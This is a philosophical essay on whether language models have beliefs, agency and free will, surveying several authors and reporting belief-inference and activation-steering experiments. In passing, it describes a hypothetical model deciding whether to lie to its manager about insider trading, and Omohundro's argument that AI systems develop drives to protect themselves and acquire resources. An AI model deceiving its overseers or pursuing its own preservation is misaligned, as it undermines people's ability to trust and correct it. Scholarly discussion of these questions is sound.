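Keshet also argues that a transformer is just a mapping from inputs to probable outputs, fitted to data by training. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the transformer has no beliefs. A sufficiently advanced neuroscientist might describe a person as a mapping from a history of stimulation to probabilities of movement, and the person would still have beliefs. List similarly points out that a computer consists of electricity flowing through chips, but software engineers couldn't do their work if they described it only at that level.

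This reply relies on functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causal role. Roughly, a state is a belief that it's raining if perceiving rain tends to produce it and if, combined with a desire to stay dry, it leads someone to take an umbrella. Keshet responds that equivalent input–output behaviour doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But this is a better response to behaviourism, which considers only behaviour, than to functionalism, which also considers the processes that produce it. Functionalists can deny that a table listing an answer to every possible question has beliefs, even if its answers match a person's.

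What functionalism implies about language models depends on which causal roles count. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on many accounts of belief and desire, language agents (language models combined with other components) can have both. One such account treats a belief as an inner sentence with the right causal powers, and language agents fit it well because they reason in English sentences. But the paper notes that psychofunctionalists might disagree, because they take the relevant roles from the scientific study of human minds, and language agents have a very different internal structure.

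Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so presumably some physical or functional difference explains why people have it and transformers don't. He needs to say what that difference is, and calling a transformer a mapping doesn't do that. If there were no relevant difference, it would be hard to justify crediting other people with intrinsic intentionality while denying it to transformers. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we have to consider both a system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent, whereas Keshet's case against transformers rests mostly on their architecture.

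*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because these models learn only to predict tokens, any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens, and any intentions they have are to predict the next one. But a system's training target doesn't determine what the system represents in order to meet it. List cites the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs about the world might help a system predict tokens. For example, a model continuing a travel guide does better if it represents where the cities are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that they had found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. Encoding a place or date isn't enough to count as a belief, but the encoded information is about the world rather than about tokens.

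### Training on results

Keshet's description of training doesn't fit many current systems. He says that a model learns from real text rather than its own output, and that sampling happens only once people use the finished model. This is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own attempts, and training favours the tokens that led to a working program, even if they were rare in human text. Keshet discusses reasoning models, but he describes methods of producing and comparing answers rather than reinforcement learning.

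The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this difference matters to agency. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he does not count systems as agents if they merely learn input–output functions, as image classifiers do, or if their designers supplied all of their useful behaviour. He considers a chatbot without fine-tuning a borderline case. He counts chatbots trained on human feedback as agents, though he has a reservation: their training rewards one reply at a time rather than a whole conversation. He also counts language models with added memory, reflection and explicit lists of goals. Training on long tasks with tools should weaken his reservation, since the reward then depends on a whole series of outputs.

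An outside origin isn't enough to make a goal derived. Natural selection, parents and teachers shaped what people care about, and people's goals are still their own. A defender of Keshet could object that even the agent's success is success only for someone else, because the developer decides what earns the reward, but that shows only that the goal came from outside.

Reinforcement learning does less to answer Keshet's claim about regarding one's actions as one's own. A coding agent can learn to produce repairs that work without regarding any of them as its own. Keshet says that a model might assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent in this way too, and a model can produce a reconciliation if someone points out the conflict. It is harder to tell whether that reconciliation would then guide what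 the model did.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's argument about randomness is stronger. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because its tokens are drawn at random. This may look like a person choosing differently on different days, but Keshet says the randomness only adds indeterminacy and doesn't make the model the author of its answers.

A guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) supports him. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and answer only "DONE". After several more questions, the user asks for the number. Suppose the program always picks the most probable token until this last answer, which it draws at random. The text and the model's internal state are identical in every run up to that point, but one run may end with 7 and another with 3. The model therefore can't have secretly chosen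 7 in one run and 3 in the other before the draw. Shkolnikov adds that even without randomness, the model's later answer doesn't show that it had chosen the number earlier, because the question itself changed the model's state.

Keshet's point defeats a bad argument for agency, but it doesn't show that models never choose. If the program always picks the most probable token, the randomness disappears and everything else about the model stays the same. A woman who tosses a coin because she can't decide between two restaurants doesn't choose how it lands, but she does choose to use a coin and abide by the result.

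If a model makes choices, we should look for them in what makes one option more probable than another. Shkolnikov gives the example of a model that has traded on inside information and has to report to its manager. If it assigns a probability of 90% to admitting the trade and 10% to denying it, it will deny the trade in one run out of ten, but those denials don't show that it prefers to lie.

Choosing also involves reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that sceptics about the moral agency of AI distinguish acting *for* reasons from merely acting in accordance with them. A cash machine that doesn't pay out from an empty account acts in accordance with a good reason, but the reason isn't the machine's. Keshet thinks reasoning models are in the same position, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score. This fairly describes a system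 that generates ten answers and returns the most common one, but it is less convincing for a model that writes down an objection to its own plan and then drops the plan because of it. To show that the objection mattered, we would need evidence that the model's behaviour depended on what it represented.

### One belief, sixteen questions

Some of this evidence comes from prediction. Defenders of the intentional stance think that successful prediction is enough to justify attributing beliefs to a system. Keshet objects that it only shows that treating the system *as if* it had beliefs is useful. List accepts the distinction but argues that if we need to assume an agent to explain what a system does, this is evidence that there really is one. He compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that assume gravity gives us reason to think gravity is real.

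Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas, asking whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

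Some questions specified the stakes. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, it is worth testing anyone whose probability of illness is above a threshold *τ* of 1/3. If the two errors are equally bad, *τ* is 1/2. To predict answers to types of question left out of the fitting, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit P(act) = *α* + *β* [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and *α* and *β* are the same for every question. Suppose that *α* is 0, *β* is 5 and the model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is 0.4. The formula gives an 81% probability of ordering the test when *τ* is 1/3, and 12% when *τ* is 1/2.

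For the most capable models, predictions of decisions from probability judgments, or the reverse, put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation for types of question or areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, so the method doesn't find beliefs in everything that produces text.

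A thermostat could not produce these results, because the same degree of belief led to different decisions when the stakes differed. But the stakes came from the prompts, so the experiment is evidence that the models have beliefs, not that they have desires of their own. The number *z* may also summarise how a model tends to judge a patient's record on each reading, rather than a state that persists between questions. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs changed noticeably while it was reasoning.

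### Looking for beliefs inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues examined the models' internal workings for HOT-3, one of the possible indicators of consciousness that Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023. A system has HOT-3 if general processes of forming beliefs and selecting actions guide its agency, and if it is strongly disposed to update its beliefs in line with its monitoring of its own thinking. The researchers don't claim to have tested for consciousness itself.

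They count as a belief any representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to an input, and as an action the model's final answer. To measure a belief's strength, they took an internal vector from the model while it reasoned and inserted it into a second run, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, the vector counted as containing the belief "Paris". They repeated the insertion at several layers and gave the vector a score of 1 if the word appeared in any of the resulting texts, and 0 otherwise. *Belief dominance* is the average score across layers and positions:

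BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| · *L*)) Σ *ψ*(*h*, *b*)

Here *g* is the text the model generated, |*g*| its number of positions, *L* the number of layers, *b* the belief and *ψ*(*h*, *b*) the score of vector *h*. With four positions and five layers, there are 20 vectors. If 12 contain "Paris" and 5 contain "New York", Paris scores 0.60 and New York 0.25, a difference of 0.35. In practice, the researchers used only the middle-to-upper layers and the positions where at least one of the two beliefs appeared.

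Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B received factual questions that they could normally answer, along with material that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the median difference between the two beliefs across 300 examples. Positive numbers favour the right answer.

| What the prompt added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
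| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention had a much smaller effect than an assertion, so the measure isn't just a count of words in the prompt. The source also mattered, though only slightly in Llama. The effects were in the same direction but weaker in a second task, where the models had to work out which noun a pronoun referred to.

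The stronger belief usually matched the model's answer. To test whether it *caused* the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a vector representing the weaker belief to the model's computation while it reasoned. This moved the final scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the belief, compared with 50% by chance. They counted these cases as successes even if the model still gave the same answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer itself changed.

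The last experiment tested self-monitoring. The models saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the beliefs had been, with no explanation of the labels, and then labelled new ones. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On the factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%. On the pronoun task, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, but Llama was barely above chance. When the researchers inserted a vector for the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text of a factual question, the proportion of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. The labels therefore depended on the model's internal state as well as the wording.

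A sceptic can still say that the measure doesn't distinguish believing from supposing. If someone tells you to treat whatever they say as authoritative, and then says that the capital of France is New York, you may think about New York a good deal and give it as your answer without believing it. The instruction to defer to the user lowered Gemma's score more than anything else in the table, possibly because it led Gemma to suppose what the user said rather than believe it. The models were also writing out their reasoning. When a model writes a passage arguing for New York, "New York" will naturally be recoverable from the passage's vectors, so belief dominance may partly track what the model is writing. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave the comparison between internal beliefs and written text to future work.

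The self-monitoring result also doesn't meet the indicator, which requires a system to *update* its beliefs based on its monitoring. The models labelled their states with some success, but the experiment doesn't show that they revised any beliefs as a result. A label that changes with an internal state also isn't necessarily a report about that state, since a thermometer's reading changes with its mercury too.

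These are good reasons to call the evidence preliminary, but they don't help Keshet much. The steering results count against his claim that the models have only statistical pattern-matching instead of beliefs, because representations of particular answers influenced what the models concluded. He could accept all the results and still deny that the representations meant anything to the models, but then he would be requiring a kind of meaning that he hasn't connected to any observable difference.

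### Three conditions for free will

List approaches the question from the other side, by asking what we need to assume to explain a system's behaviour. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from.
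- *Causal control*: its intentional states are what make the difference to its actions.

List argues that any explanation in terms of agency already assumes that the agent had alternatives. If we explain a vote by a voter's preferences, we assume that she could have voted for another party. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other. List thinks that Luther could have renounced it, but only by giving up his values.

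It is less obvious how a computer running a deterministic program could have alternatives. List's answer is that this depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a customer-service agent always picks the most probable token, so that the exact text it receives determines its reply. A customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline. The agent represents the deadline correctly, and its goals are to follow the shop's policy and to keep customers happy. Many different texts fit this description, and the agent might grant the refund after some and refuse it after others. Both choices are therefore possible given its beliefs and goals, even though its exact state allows only one reply.

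Counting this as freedom may seem odd if the outcome depends on whether the customer wrote "hello" or "hi". List could reply that people's decisions may also depend on tiny differences in how their neurons fire. For this reason, the third condition matters as much as the second. A mental state controls an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. If you raise your arm to vote yes, your intention meets this test, but the exact state of your neurons doesn't, because you would have raised your arm in many other states too. An agent whose refunds depended on the customer's greeting would fail this test.

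The steering experiments are directly relevant to this condition because they involved changing a representation and observing the effect on the answer. Their modest success rates suggest that belief dominance has some effect on a model's answers, but not that it reliably controls them.

List doesn't attribute free will to everything we can describe in terms of goals. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. A chess computer follows a fixed rule from one position to the next, but so does a language model that always picks the most probable token. List treats the two differently because non-intentional explanations may be infeasible in practice for a very complex system. This makes the verdict depend partly on our limitations. A strong chess program is also too complex for anyone to predict from its code by hand, and people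 who play against it do better if they ask what it is trying to achieve. List could respond that complexity is only evidence of agency, but then better methods of explaining a model's internals might weaken that evidence without changing the model.

In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applies List's three conditions to Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent built on a language model, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to the abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Martela calls this *functional* free will, which doesn't require consciousness, and contrasts it with *physical* free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the contrast because he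 thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

Martela goes further than List, who sets out the criteria without claiming that any current system meets them, but Martela's conclusion is less secure. Spitenik can't provide evidence about real systems, because its behaviour is invented. Voyager is a better example, but "only viable" is too strong, because an engineer could often explain what Voyager did by citing the instructions its software gave to the language model. An explanation in terms of goals would usually be shorter, which supports calling it useful but not calling it the only viable one.

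List and Keshet both think that an agent can have free will even if its choices are predictable. For example, List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and he still chooses it even though his friends can predict it. *Free will as structured unpredictability*, by contrast, defines free will as a capacity for meaningful choice "beyond deterministic prediction". List and Keshet disagree with each other about what makes a choice an agent's own. Keshet thinks the agent has to regard the choice as its own and stand behind it, while List requires only that the agent's intentional states explain what it did.

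List's requirements are weaker partly because he doesn't tie free will so closely to responsibility. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Martela also says that free will isn't sufficient for responsibility, but he suggests that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents as the agents gain more freedom. That shift doesn't follow from the three conditions. A drone could meet all of them without such moral understanding, and the people who built and launched it would still be responsible for the deaths it caused.

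## Whether an agent must have needs, a living body or consciousness

A drone could act on its goals, have alternatives and control what it does, as List requires, without needing or feeling anything. Some philosophers think such a drone would not be an agent, or at least not an agent of the human kind, but they disagree about what it would lack. The least demanding proposal is that an agent must have needs of its own. A stronger one is that it must keep itself in existence, as living things do. The strongest is that it must be conscious, which presumably excludes some living things, such as bacteria.

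### Needs of one's own

Like Bello and Bridewell, the philosopher Carlos Montemayor thinks that attention is central to agency, but he ties it to what an agent needs. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he defines attention as the capacity to identify salient information, meaning information that bears on the agent's needs, while inhibiting the rest. *Cognitive needs* are the conditions an agent has to meet, and the problems it has to solve, to maintain its well-being and become more independent. They include biological, emotional and rational needs. He considers an agent autonomous if it relies on its own capacities to satisfy them.

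Montemayor calls the autonomous use of capacities that lead to knowledge *epistemic agency*. He thinks attention is enough for it, even without phenomenal consciousness (the subjective character of experience, such as what pain feels like). He argues that attention can occur without consciousness and already explains how an agent acquires and uses knowledge. He is less sure about moral agency, which involves empathy and may therefore require consciousness.

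Montemayor can hold that attention is sufficient for epistemic agency and that needs are necessary for it, because in his account attention requires needs. A system that ranks tokens by relevance doesn't attend in his sense unless the ranking serves the system's own needs. He warns that "attention" means something very different in machine learning, and that what AI systems do under that name may only imitate attention.

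Montemayor distinguishes two kinds of intelligence using terms from logic, where two descriptions can apply to exactly the same things (have the same extension) but differ in meaning (intension). *Extensionally equivalent intelligence*, or EEI, is at least as reliable and accurate as human intelligence, but it lacks the integrated agency that connects motivations with the satisfaction of needs. An EEI system only optimises its processing of information, and it depends on an outside agent to interpret what it does. *Intensionally equivalent intelligence*, or IEI, involves agency and motivations similar to those of humans. An IEI system performs a task because it is motivated to attend to things that satisfy its own cognitive needs. EEI roughly corresponds to being human-level in performance, and IEI to being human-level in kind. Montemayor says one could argue that all the AI of 2023 was EEI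 "in the best of cases".

The difference should show most clearly in which problems a system takes up. Montemayor observes that children partly determine for themselves what to pay attention to, and that people constantly reorganise their goals. Suppose a hospital asks two assistants which ward has the longest waits. Both answer correctly, but one also notices that another ward has recorded no infections for a year and investigates without being asked. We would expect this of IEI, but it isn't proof, because a program trained to flag anomalies would do the same. Montemayor also cites research on algorithms that generate problems as well as solve them.

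The account also depends on what counts as a need. In his glossary, Montemayor says that motivations include "desires or needs" of many kinds. If every desire is a need, the condition adds little to the standard theory, which already requires agents to have desires. If needs are only what an agent's well-being requires, we have to know what is good or bad for a system. For people, this depends partly on how they feel, but Montemayor can't rely on feelings if epistemic agency doesn't require consciousness. He could say that well-being consists in getting what one wants, but then needs would again depend on desires. Needs might instead depend on survival, since a plant needs water to live whether or not it feels anything.

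In this narrower sense, the condition probably excludes today's language models, since it is hard to name anything a model has to obtain for its own good. It doesn't exclude the transformer as a design, because whether a system has needs doesn't depend on how it combines information from different tokens. It doesn't exclude every machine either, and Montemayor thinks an artificial agent with genuine attention may eventually be possible.

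### Keeping oneself in existence

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) base agency on the kind of self-maintenance found in living things. They concede that language models easily count as agents if having a mind just means drawing inferences from representations of the world. But they think this makes agency too easy to achieve, because not everything a system produces is an action. Being blown toward a bicycle by the wind, for example, is not an action in the way that reaching for it is.

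Their own account comes from embodied and enactive theories, which explain minds through the way living bodies sustain themselves and deal with their surroundings. An autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

- *Individuality*: it produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- *Normativity*: what is good or bad for it follows from what it needs in order to continue, not from a standard that someone else sets.
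- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of its interaction with the environment, and it regulates that interaction according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces both its membrane and the chemical network that keeps the metabolism going. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what that network requires, and it acts accordingly when it swims toward sugar. By contrast, when a nurse cares for a patient, the result may be good by the patient's own norms, but the care isn't the patient's action.

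Barandiaran and Almendros extend self-maintenance beyond metabolism to habits, which can sustain themselves because acting on a habit strengthens it. Over time, a person's habits form an identity, and that identity brings norms with it. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for example, will work hard to get the lines of an article right.

A language model fails the individuality condition, they argue, because people create and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. Its parameters are the same after a conversation as before. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform this text, or the hardware, which stays the same whatever it computes.

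A language model's dependence on people is the weakest part of this argument, because a woman with locked-in syndrome also relies on others to keep her alive, and she is an agent. The relevant difference is that her body still replaces its own cells, whereas nothing the model does rebuilds it.

The model fails the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for it when it answers badly, and because the measure of error used to train it came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Their behaviour no longer fits this claim, because a Llama model that McKenzie and colleagues steered off topic sometimes stopped and corrected itself without a prompt. The main argument still holds, since a model could correct all its errors and still have nothing at stake in making them.

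The model partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros compare its response to a prompt to something rolling downhill. But its outputs become part of its later input, so inside a scaffold it can change its own course. They liken it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency through notes and photographs. But Leonard is plainly an agent, so needing external notes can't disqualify a model. The case against the model has to rest on the other two conditions.

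Barandiaran and Almendros don't consider language models trivial devices. They call ChatGPT an *interlocutor automaton*. An automaton can carry out complicated operations without human help but can't define its own norms, and people can converse with this one and give it commands in ordinary language. They also call it a "library-that-talks", because it makes an enormous body of human writing available in conversation. They use "task" for anything that is an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does it. Repairing a billing program is a task in this sense. The word is useful for describing what models do without assuming an answer to whether they act, but it gives no further reason to think that the machine's repair is not an action.

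We can test the account by applying its conditions to a company and to a robot that must recharge itself.

| | Company | Robot that recharges itself |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Largely: it replaces staff who leave and pays for its premises from what it earns, though the law helps to define its boundary | Barely: it keeps itself running but doesn't make or repair its parts |
| Normativity | Partly: it fails if it can't cover its costs, whatever its founders wanted, but they chose its purpose | Doubtful: an empty battery stops it, but its designer decided when it should look for power |
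| Interactional asymmetry | Yes, through its members: it launches products and sues competitors | Yes, at least when it sets off for the charger |

A company maintains itself surprisingly well for something without a body of its own. Someone who thinks that companies aren't agents could object that a company sustains itself only through its members' work, but they would then have to accept that self-maintenance at the level of the whole isn't enough for agency.

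Depending on electricity doesn't disqualify the robot, since a bacterium depends on sugar. The difference is that a robot without power stays intact and works again once someone plugs it in, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart. But if the robot kept everything it had learned in memory that was erased whenever it lost power, its habits would last only as long as they kept bringing it back to the charger. Such habits would be fairly close to the self-sustaining network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros find in people, and it is unclear how much more a robot would need to "at least" sustain itself.

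Agents that act against their own survival are a harder problem for the account. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that a hunger striker who refuses food for a cause is preserving her identity as a person of conviction rather than her body. That explanation isn't plausible for a Pacific salmon, which swims upstream to spawn and then dies. They could reply that an agent must be a self-maintaining system but needn't maintain itself in everything it does. The salmon would then still count as an agent, but self-maintenance would no longer explain why reaching the spawning ground counts as success for it.

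If the account is right, it excludes today's language models, with or without a scaffold. This doesn't depend on their being transformers, since an older network that translated word by word would fail for the same reasons. A transformer that kept learning from its own actions would come a little closer to meeting the three conditions, because its activity would change it. The account doesn't exclude every machine, since one that rebuilt its own parts might meet all three.

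### Goals from evolution, parents and designers

Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models' goals come from outside, and they count this against the models. One objection, which also applies to Keshet, is that people got their first goals from evolution, parents and teachers, and those goals are still their own.

A goal can be an agent's own even if someone else intended the agent to have it. Suppose a girl's parents decided before she was born that she would be a pianist, and she now loves the piano. Her wish to play is no less hers because they planned it. So a machine's goals could be its own even though its designers intended them, while evolution intends nothing. Evolved goals also don't always serve the creature that has them, since pursuing the goal of spawning kills a salmon. A machine's goals could therefore be its own even if they serve its owner.

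A designer's goal might also lead a machine to look after itself. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, discusses the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, because this helps them achieve whatever goals they have. Véliz thinks "drive" is a misleading word because the system feels no pull. Barandiaran and Almendros could instead answer that such a machine would protect itself for the sake of its task, whereas the bacterium has goals because it needs to maintain itself.

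The standard theory supports the objection. Coeckelbergh (2009) notes in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that the mental state that leads to an action may have an external cause. If a hypnotist gives a man the desire to open a window and he opens it because of that desire, he has opened it intentionally, even if he wasn't free.

The best reply is that a goal is an agent's own only if the agent can assess it and give it up. At seventeen, the pianist may decide that she would rather study chemistry. Véliz argues that algorithms can't reconsider their goals like this. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking in poor areas for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms can't ask whether it is right to prey on such people or quit for a more ethical job, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist.

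This reply doesn't require anyone to choose their values from nothing, since the pianist may judge the piano by other values her parents taught her. But the reply isn't true of agents in general. A cat can't reconsider its interest in birds, yet it pursues a goal of its own when it stalks one. The ability to assess one's goals is a plausible condition for agency that is human-level in kind, but not for agency in general.

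Véliz's examples also fit language models less well than they fit the single-purpose algorithms of 2021. Barandiaran and Almendros describe Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and learns to produce the revised answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers preferred by another model trained on the same principles. A model trained this way might refuse to write the college's advertisements and explain that they exploit people. It would be using its developers' principles to reject its user's goal, much as the pianist might use values her parents gave her to reject their plan.

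Véliz also says that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it one way or another. Yet a user can often change what a language model does by writing an argument, without altering the program. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input. There would be better evidence that the model assesses arguments if good ones changed what the model did and bad ones that sounded similar didn't.

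The more difficult test is whether a model could revise the principles it learned in training. It can write a criticism of them, but a conversation doesn't change its parameters, so the revision would have no effect once the criticism was gone from its input. Today's systems have this limit, but a system that continued to learn could retain such a revision.

### Why moral agency might require consciousness

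More fundamentally, Véliz doubts that the model's refusal is its own because she thinks an entity must be able to feel approval of a goal to endorse it.

She develops this through the idea of a moral zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but since it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

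1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value things, which takes more than having a list of priorities with numbers attached.
3. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't value anything.
4. Therefore, a being without feelings can't be a moral agent.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Véliz supports with David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally and that we also need sentiments. When we consider hurting someone, she says, we remember what pain is like and flinch.

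Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from accountability instead. To be accountable, an agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, identify the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness. As Coeckelbergh summarizes the argument, free choice involves conscious deliberation, and punishment works by producing an unpleasant mental state. Himma adds that it seems irrational to praise or blame something that can't feel pride or shame.

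Semler (2025) gives the main reply to both in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. On praise and blame, she says that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place if the agent felt nothing, but the agent could still be praiseworthy for doing something because it was right. On moral understanding, she distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from knowing about pain. An unconscious agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we don't know what its suffering is like.

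Véliz can accept the octopus example, because she thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is enough and that we needn't have felt every kind. Semler admits that the people in her examples are conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But Semler is right to ask why a slight experience of pain should make the difference if knowing everything else about pain doesn't.

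Véliz also makes the practical argument that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we may blame them and let off the people who built and deployed them. This is a good reason to be careful about assigning blame, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't moral agents. People might be just as tempted to blame a machine that really was a moral agent, and its makers could still share the responsibility.

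### Whether the arguments reach agency as such

In Himma's view, an agent need not be a moral agent. He counts dogs as agents, although they aren't accountable for what they do, and says sophisticated computers would be artificial agents if they satisfied the criteria for agency. Véliz's argument is also about moral agency, and it defines an agent simply as an entity that can be the source of action.

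She suggests that nothing moves a zombie, so whatever goal it pursues isn't its own. If that is right, however, it should apply to fetching a glass of water as much as to helping a stranger, and a zombie might never really act.

But something can "move" an agent either by causing it to act or by making it feel a pull to act. A zombie is moved in the first sense, because it has internal states that make it fetch the water just as our desires make us fetch it. Many ordinary actions seem to happen without a felt pull. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard and needn't feel anything in wanting it. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything either, and Semler argues that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness.

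These examples show that a particular belief or desire can occur without a feeling, but not that a being that never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. Similarly, the fact that any one banknote might be a forgery doesn't mean they all could be. Perhaps Thea's wish for the marker counts as a desire only because it serves something she cares about and could have feelings about. Semler replies that her further wish to share her knowledge needn't involve a feeling either, but Thea is still a conscious person.

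Even so, the argument that agency in general requires consciousness is weak. On the standard theory, mental states explain action by causing it, so anyone who defends the requirement has to explain what feelings add to those causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beings that cannot act intentionally still seem capable of genuine agency. If so, something could be a simpler kind of agent even if all beliefs and desires depended on consciousness.

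Consciousness may matter more for agency that is human-level in kind. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that, on some plausible views, autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness. If human agency includes governing oneself by values one endorses, and endorsing them requires feeling, then an unconscious machine could be an agent but not one of the human kind. But endorsement may not require feeling. A man so depressed that nothing gives him pleasure may still get up to feed his dog because he thinks he should. He seems to endorse this without any feeling of approval. He can still suffer, however, and he has cared about the dog in the past, so his case doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could endorse anything.

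Requiring consciousness for agency would exclude every machine only if no machine could be conscious. Véliz thinks it's possible that only beings with biological bodies can feel, because a racing heart and goose bumps are part of how we feel and think. Under attention schema theory, by contrast, a machine might be conscious if it had the right kind of model of its own attention. The requirement isn't specific to transformers, and whether it excludes today's systems depends on whether they feel anything. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say they do.

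Coeckelbergh thinks we can't settle such questions by looking for mental states, since we can't observe them even in other people. He proposes ascribing "virtual" agency and responsibility to machines according to how they appear to us. His proposal may describe how people will treat humanoid robots, but a robot could appear to regret breaking a promise even if it had never made a commitment.

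## Which entity is the agent, and whether it can keep an intention over time

Keeping a promise, saving for a house and finishing a degree all require a person to keep an intention until she has carried it out. A student who decided afresh every minute whether to continue her degree would be unlikely to finish it, and nobody could rely on her promises. An artificial agent with human-level agency would therefore need something that maintains its intentions over time, and it isn't obvious what in an AI system could do this.

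### Intentions as parts of plans

Michael Bratman's account of intention starts from the difference between wanting to do something and having decided to do it. In a 1990 passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides, he gives the example of playing basketball this afternoon. If he merely wants to play, that desire competes with his other desires. Once he intends to play, "the matter is settled", and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons and goes when the afternoon comes.

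*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes Bratman as treating intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. Someone can intend to play basketball before deciding how to get to the court. Because of that intention, she has to work out how to get there, and she rules out conflicting options, such as seeing a film at the same time. She also checks whether she is succeeding, so she tries another route if the bus doesn't come.

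### When an agent may give up a goal

The formal account of commitment that Bello and Bridewell draw on comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who wanted to capture these roles. Their central notion is the persistent goal:

(P-GOAL *x* *φ*) ≡ (GOAL *x* (LATER *φ*)) ∧ (BEL *x* ¬*φ*) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL *x* *φ*) ∨ (BEL *x* □¬*φ*)) ¬(GOAL *x* (LATER *φ*))]

Here *x* is the agent and *φ* is what it wants to bring about. LATER *φ* means that *φ* is false now but will become true, BEL stands for belief, and □¬*φ* means that *φ* will never be true. The agent wants *φ* to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and keeps the goal at least until it believes that *φ* is true or never will be.

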